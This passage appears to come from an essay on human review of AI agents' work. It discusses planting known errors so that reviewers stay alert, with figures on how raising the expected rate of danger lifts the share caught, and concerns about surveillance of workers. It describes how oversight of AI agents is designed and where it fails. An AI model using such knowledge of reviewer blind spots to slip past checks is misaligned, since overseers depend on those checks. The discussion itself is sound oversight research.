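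Planted dangers are the most interesting untested remedy. Anthropic used them to measure how many dangers people catch, but not to keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations plant known errors in agents' work and give reviewers a break, a different task or more training when they miss one. Planting could also make danger seem less rare. In the earlier model, raising the expected rate of danger from one in 100 to one in 30 lifts the share caught from 5% to 17%. An organisation would have to add about 24 planted dangers to every 1,000 requests to reach that rate, or slightly more than one a day for someone who answers 50 requests a day. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted dangers, and might resent the tests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.
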